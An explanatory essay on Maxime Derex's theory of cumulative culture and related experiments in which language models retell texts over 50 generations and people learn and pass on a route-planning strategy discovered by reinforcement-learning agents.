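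In this paper, a natural phenomenon is something in the environment with a reliable effect that people can use. Hard, sharp edges cut softer material, for example, and bent wood stores energy. Derex calls it Type I cumulative culture when people improve a tool using a fixed set of these phenomena, and Type II when they add new ones. Early bicycles had no pedals, and riders pushed themselves along with their feet. Pedals on the front wheel added leverage (Type II), and makers then built bigger and bigger front wheels to go further with each turn of the pedals (Type I). This made bicycles dangerously unstable, which limited further improvement until the chain drive (Type II) let a small wheel go fast.

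Type I improvement always ends at some best possible version, but Type II has no such limit because using one phenomenon often reveals others. People who kept fires going would have noticed that heat hardens wood and makes food easier to digest. Some discoveries become useful only after others are made, which can take a long time. The ancient Greeks knew that rubbed amber attracts light objects, but electricity remained a curiosity until 1600.

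The distinction also limits what Derex's own experiments can show. He classes the wheel task as Type I, along with most of the tasks used to study cumulative culture in people. A lone participant could find the best wheel setup by luck, so the result is not strictly beyond what one person could produce. But nobody would make a bow by luck, because elastic wood is useless for hunting until someone combines it with other things. Derex thinks Type II probably requires causal reasoning, long-term goals and a willingness to work for an uncertain reward. His claim that technology can improve without causal understanding therefore applies mainly to Type I.

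He has also given a conference talk on this argument. It is the only talk listed under his name on the video site Underline that has no co-authors.

In the March 2026 encyclopedia entry, Derex suggests that open-endedness may describe human culture better than the accumulation of improvements does. An open-ended system keeps producing new and increasingly varied things. He suggests open-endedness may depend on creating new goals, combining simple parts into larger wholes, and reasoning by analogy.

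The entry then links this to research on open-ended learning in AI, which aims to build systems that acquire new skills on their own without a fixed list of tasks. Derex cites a 2022 survey of "autotelic" agents, which set their own goals. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer co-wrote both the survey and "Machine culture". Derex covers the link in only two sentences and doesn't explain how to build such a system or discuss whether one that chose its own goals would be safe. He does not appear to have given his own views on AI risk, alignment or regulation in any interview, talk or post.

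## Experiments with language models and learning algorithms

Since *Machine culture*, Derex has co-written two experimental papers that test parts of its argument. In one, language models pass texts to each other without human participants. In the other, people learn a strategy from a machine and pass it on to other people. Other researchers led both projects. Derex is sixth of eight authors on the language-model paper and fourth of seven on the other.

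### Language models playing Telephone

Bartlett's participants changed stories in a consistent direction, replacing the unfamiliar with the familiar. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar pattern in language models in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. Most of the team worked at Inria, a French computer science institute, and the project started at a hackathon. The team presented the paper in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

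They were looking for cultural attractors, forms towards which transmitted content tends to converge from many different starting points. Content converges if everyone who passes it on changes it in roughly the same direction, even if nobody prefers the resulting form or chooses it for its success.

Each chain began with a news article, scientific abstract or social media comment written by a person. A language model received this text with one of three instructions: rephrase it without changing its meaning, write something original inspired by it, or continue it. A fresh copy of the same model then received only the new text, with the same instruction, and so on for 50 generations. With 20 starting texts, six models, three instructions and five repeats of each combination, this made 1,800 chains and 90,000 texts.

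One starting text was an angry online comment in which a Vietnam veteran told another user that they were no friend. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, it was a stiff but recognisable message ending the friendship. The "inspiration" chain ended with a paragraph about the value of authentic connections, and the "continue" chain with a tribute to a dead friend.

The team scored four properties of every text automatically:

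- Toxicity is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the text is to be rude or disrespectful.
- Positivity runs from −1 to 1 and comes from a list of words rated as positive or negative.
- Difficulty is the Gunning fog index, which uses sentence length and the share of long words to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs.
- Length is the number of characters.

None of these measures shows whether a text is still accurate, or any good.

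### Calculating an attractor

For each model and instruction, the team compared the scores of 100 texts at the start and end of their chains, and fitted a straight line:

final score = *I* + *s* × initial score

If *s* is 0, all texts are expected to end with the same score, whatever score they started with. The closer *s* is to 1, the more of their original differences the texts keep. The attractor's position is *I* / (1 − *s*), the score that the line leaves unchanged, and its strength is 1 − *s*.

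Suppose that for positivity *I* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.4. A gloomy text that starts at −0.8 should end at −0.02, and a cheerful one that starts at 1 should end at 0.7. A text that starts at 0.5 stays there, since 0.3 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5. The strength is 0.6, so another 50 generations should remove 60 percent of the remaining distance to 0.5. The gloomy text would then reach 0.29, and 0.42 after 50 more.

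By this definition, all 72 combinations of model, instruction and property had an attractor. Even a very weak pull counts, so the attractors' strengths are more informative than their presence. A single line also can't describe two attractors. For both Llama 3 models, positivity scores split into two clusters, and the attractor's calculated position may lie between them, where few texts end up.

### What happened to the texts

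Attractors were stronger when the instruction left the model more freedom. The "continue" instruction produced attractors 0.22 to 0.42 stronger than "rephrase" (95 percent credible interval), with "inspiration" in between. These instructions differ in other ways too, so the team asked Llama 3 8B for changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical", with the rest of the wording unchanged. More freedom again meant stronger attraction, except for length.

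Attractors were stronger for toxicity than for positivity (by 0.13 to 0.36) or length (by 0.24 to 0.47). Toxicity scores quickly fell to almost zero. Texts also became more positive when the models had more freedom, and the attractor for positivity was 0.09 to 0.45 higher in the "continue" task than in the "rephrase" task.

GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them. The formal comparison found no reliable difference between models in the position of the length attractor, but it seems to have been based on the assumption that differences would be two or three units at most. That limit suits a score between −1 and 1 but is far too small for a character count.

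Training a model to follow instructions strengthened the pull towards low toxicity but hardly changed the level it pulled towards. Versions without this training already tended towards low toxicity, perhaps because developers had filtered the models' training text.

Some chains broke down. In one about making Chinese chess accessible to disabled players, the number of hashtags in Mistral 7B's texts rose from 12 to 283 in a single step, and later texts contained little else. The team removed such hashtags before the main analysis.

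Perez and colleagues conclude that judging a model on single answers, as developers mostly do, can miss how its output changes over many steps. In one example, Mistral 7B's text was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but Llama's was much less toxic after nine. This reversal comes from a single starting text, but in most conditions the scores after many steps differed significantly from those after one.

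Unlike the wheel experiment, these chains had no score to improve and no way to select better texts. They show how models distort what they pass on, but not whether models could accumulate improvements.

All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact strengths and positions of their attractors describe only older models. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B had weaker attractors than three of the other models, but two models are too few to show that attraction fades as models improve. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found attractors in a related setting, where seven newer models debated 20 controversial topics in pairs. A model debating itself settled into its own typical pattern whatever the topic, and in mixed pairs some models influenced their partners more than others did. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*,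 studied model collapse, which involves retraining the models, unlike the chains run with the six models.

### A machine's solution that people soon lost

People also change what they copy, which could erase anything a machine teaches them. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in an experiment without Derex, reported in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. Their 177 participants planned routes through small networks, where each move gained or lost points. People tend to dismiss a route once they see a large loss on it, even if larger gains follow.

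The team ran two chains of eight players on each of 800 networks. Each player watched the previous player's route and then entered one on the same network. One chain was all human, and in the other an algorithm replaced the second player. The algorithm played about as well as a person but accepted large losses much more readily.

On networks where avoiding losses was a mistake, the person right after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than otherwise expected. The next person gained about 13 points, which could be chance, and later players gained nothing. At equal scores, people copied about 17 percent fewer moves from the algorithm than from a person. They didn't know which routes came from an algorithm, so distrust of machines can't explain the difference. People also copied human routes less when they included large losses.

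### A machine's strategy that lasted

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, got a different result with a redesigned task. Each network now had 12 nodes, and players made ten moves. A link could add 400, 200, 100 or 0 points to a player's score, or subtract 50. Players could reach the 400-point links only after at least three losses, and they couldn't see those links in advance.

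Someone who avoided losses could earn at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points. Someone who took the losses first could earn 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650. That player would be 750 points behind after three moves and take the lead only on the seventh.

The machine players were small neural networks that learned by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. The program estimated the value of each move as its immediate points plus 0.99 times the value of the best next move. Once it had found a 400-point link, part of that value passed back to the point-losing moves that led there. The program practised on 1,000 networks in about five minutes, while people had time for six. It also settled on the cautious strategy before it found the better one.

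People were handicapped by a lack of practice and by a tendency to avoid losses. Their odds of taking a route with three losses were about 70 percent lower than if they had moved at random.

The experiment had 1,155 human participants in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of the populations, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation. All other players were human. From the second generation on, participants saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player solve four networks, repeated the moves and tried each network themselves. They then solved four new networks for the next generation to watch. Participants knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

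Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 mixed populations, people learned it from the machines. In nine of those populations, at least one player in each of the four human generations after the machines used the strategy. The other six lost it.

In the generation that could learn directly from machines, 90 percent of people chose to do so, probably because of the machines' scores, since 86.7 percent of all learners chose the highest scorer available. By the last generation, everyone in the mixed populations could trace their learning back to a machine, including people in the six populations that had lost the strategy.

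Mixed populations scored about 405 points more than human-only ones in the generation right after the machines, and about 229 more three generations later. Both differences are clear, but their uncertainty ranges overlap, so it is unclear whether the advantage shrank. Brinkmann and colleagues cite Derex's 2013 experiment on group size to suggest that larger populations would be less likely to lose such a strategy.

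About 30 to 50 percent of people in each later generation of the mixed populations described the strategy in writing, compared with almost nobody in the human-only populations. Nobody passed these descriptions on, so people must have worked out the rule from watching and playing. In the wheel experiment, the wheels improved but measured understanding did not. However, "accept losses early" is much simpler than the physics of a wheel, and a player can state it without knowing why it works.

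### Three conditions for lasting influence

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's discovery can permanently change human culture if it is hard for people to find (variation), easy enough to learn and pass on (transmission), and visibly better than what they already do (selection). AlphaFold's predictions are excellent, but it does not meet the transmission condition because biologists have not learned to predict protein shapes the way it does.

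The 2022 and 2026 results fit this account, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered.

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine players | One, in the second generation | Three of eight, in the first generation |
| Machine's skill | About the same as a person's | Far better than a typical person's |
| Whom people could copy | Only the previous player | One of five players, with scores shown |
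| What people passed on | A route through one network | A strategy for new networks |
| Machine's influence | Gone within about two generations | Lasted to the end in 9 of 15 populations |

The 2026 experiment used a single task, so the team varied the conditions in a simulation with 20 generations of 20 agents, adding five machines to the first generation. Simulated humans had ten tries each and used the better strategy in only about 1 percent of them. Machines had at least 1,000 tries and, in some runs, used it in half of them.

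If each try at the better strategy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a simulated human has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it, and 400 simulated humans together have a 4 percent chance. Five unbiased machines, making 1,000 tries each, together have a 92 percent chance.

Even after an agent found the strategy, it could still die out in the simulation. This happened when the strategy was hard to pass on, when agents were poor at choosing successful agents to copy, or when scores were too noisy to be a good guide. The preprint *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier simulation with a similar result, in which machines had no lasting effect if agents copied someone at random. The simulations show that the three conditions are consistent with each other, but they can't show that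 people behave this way, because the researchers wrote the learning rules.

The team also designed the human task to meet the conditions. In pilot studies, people found simple strategies without help but couldn't learn ones that required long, exact sequences of moves. The final task lies between these extremes. Nobody knows how many real problems fall in the same range.

The experiment also does not show that it matters whether a discovery comes from a machine. The machines found the strategy, but no population started with people who already knew it, and such people might have spread it just as well. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release for the study, *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), nevertheless announces the beginning of an "age of machine culture", which is a broad conclusion to draw from a 14-minute online game.

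Participants also saw accurate scores before choosing whom to copy. Without those scores, a strategy that starts with losses would look like a mistake to anyone who judged it by its early results. A high score was always good for the player in this game, but people who copy the top scorer might adopt a harmful strategy just as readily if it scored well. Brinkmann and colleagues acknowledge that machines may find strategies that people have avoided for ethical reasons, although no participant had to decide whether to copy such a strategy.
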